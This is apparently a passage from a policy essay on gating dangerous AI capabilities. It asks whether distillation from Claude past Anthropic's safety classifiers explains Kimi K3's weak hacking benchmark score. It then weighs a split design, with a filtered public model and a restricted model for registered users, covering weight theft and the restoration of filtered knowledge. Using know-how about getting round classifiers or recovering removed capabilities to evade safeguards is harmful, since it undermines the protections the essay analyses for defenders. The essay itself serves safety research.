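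On ExploitBench, the leading US models averaged 76.2%, more than twice Kimi K3's score, while the gap on general benchmarks was much smaller. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, and The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain the difference. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agent tasks, Anthropic's classifiers would have kept most of the advanced hacking out of the data.

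The mechanism is plausible, since Lee and colleagues' student model learned almost no Korean from a teacher that had unlearned it. It is less clear that the same thing happened to Kimi K3. The Decoder points out that UK AISI / CAISI tested the US models with their system-level safeguards off, which revealed skills that ordinary customers could hardly reach. This shows that the US models had skills for safeguards to withhold, but that would be equally true if Moonshot had never used any of Claude's answers.

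Moonshot also had little time to copy Fable. Fable 5 had been publicly available for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. That might have been enough time to collect some answers for late training, but Moonshot could have collected far more from older Claude models. Even without safeguards, Opus 4.8 did not score much higher than Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, so a model trained on Opus 4.8's answers could have scored close to Kimi K3 without any gate.

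A simpler explanation is that Kimi K3 was behind in general. The joint assessment's trend lines show that Chinese models have improved at cyber tasks since early 2025 but have stayed behind American ones. The Decoder says the new results fit the UK institute's earlier estimate of the lag. A general lag would explain the low cyber score without involving distillation, but it doesn't explain as well why the gap was smaller on general benchmarks.

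Moonshot may also have given Kimi K3 little practice at security tasks. Three months later, further training had more than doubled the model's score on the company's in-house test, even without the security data. If the classifiers on American models had kept Kimi K3 from gaining the skill, its successor soon gained it anyway.

The size of the gap is also uncertain, because the assessment's estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability came from ExploitBench alone, while estimates for other models drew on more tests. But Kimi K3 also did worse than the leading US models on the simulated company network, so the weakness is probably real.

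General lag and a lack of practice seem enough to explain most of the result, though distillation may also contribute. A developer could test the distillation explanation directly by training two copies of a small model on the same number of answers from one teacher, with the teacher's classifiers on for the first copy and off for the second. If the first copy did much worse at hacking and about as well at everything else, the classifiers would have limited what distillation could transfer.

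Even then, a gate would probably protect specific facts better than general skills. A student that learns advanced programming from the teacher's permitted answers can practise security exercises afterwards, so the gate would delay its hacking skill by however long that practice takes. In the timeline, this delay could lengthen the rivals' lag for the gated ability, which helps defenders if they need more than six months and the gate holds that long.

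### A filtered public model and a restricted one

Kyle O'Brien, who led the *Deep Ignorance* paper, has proposed combining gating and removal. The developer would pretrain one model on filtered text and make two copies after mid-training. The first copy would go through ordinary post-training and serve more than 99% of users. O'Brien guesses that it might remain useful up to about the first year of a PhD in the filtered subject. The second copy would train on the text the filter removed, along with any other sensitive dual-use material, before its own post-training. Only registered users, such as biologists, could use it.

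The proposal is based on the assumption that a small group of scientists gets most of the benefit from the knowledge, while the general public poses most of the risk of misuse. If that is true, separating the two groups loses little of the benefit. The proposal would work less well if much of the useful research came from students, small companies or people in countries where registration is difficult.

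Pretraining one model on filtered data and then training a copy of it on the removed documents would take much less computation than pretraining two models from scratch. If the documents that the stronger filter removed in *Deep Ignorance* are of average length, they contain about 47 billion tokens, and one pass through them would take around 8.5% as much computation as the original training. The developer would also have to post-train both models. GRAM, which uses removable modules, might achieve a similar separation in a single run.

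Stealing the public model would no longer give someone the filtered knowledge, and neither would training another model on its answers. The restricted model would still be worth stealing, but it would have far fewer users, so the developer could keep it on fewer computers and guard them more closely.

If the extra training takes one month in the invented timeline, registered defenders start in month 1 and finish in month 5, still before the rival's model appears. If somebody steals the restricted weights in month 3, the exposure lasts two months, compared with one month under the ordinary three-month gate. The second training stage therefore shortens defenders' head start, and it is worthwhile only if it makes theft sufficiently less likely or if the developer wants to publish the other model.

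Some weaknesses of gating would remain. A government could still order the company to open or close access to the restricted model, and the company's own staff could use it however they liked. The proposal also depends on the filter working. Filtering suits detailed virology much better than hacking, and it suits AI research even less, since most customers would have little use for a model without knowledge of programming or machine learning.

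A language-model developer could also publish the weights of its filtered copy, as EvolutionaryScale did with ESM3-open. The developer would first need to measure how much training it takes to restore the missing knowledge, because anyone who downloaded the weights could try to restore it.
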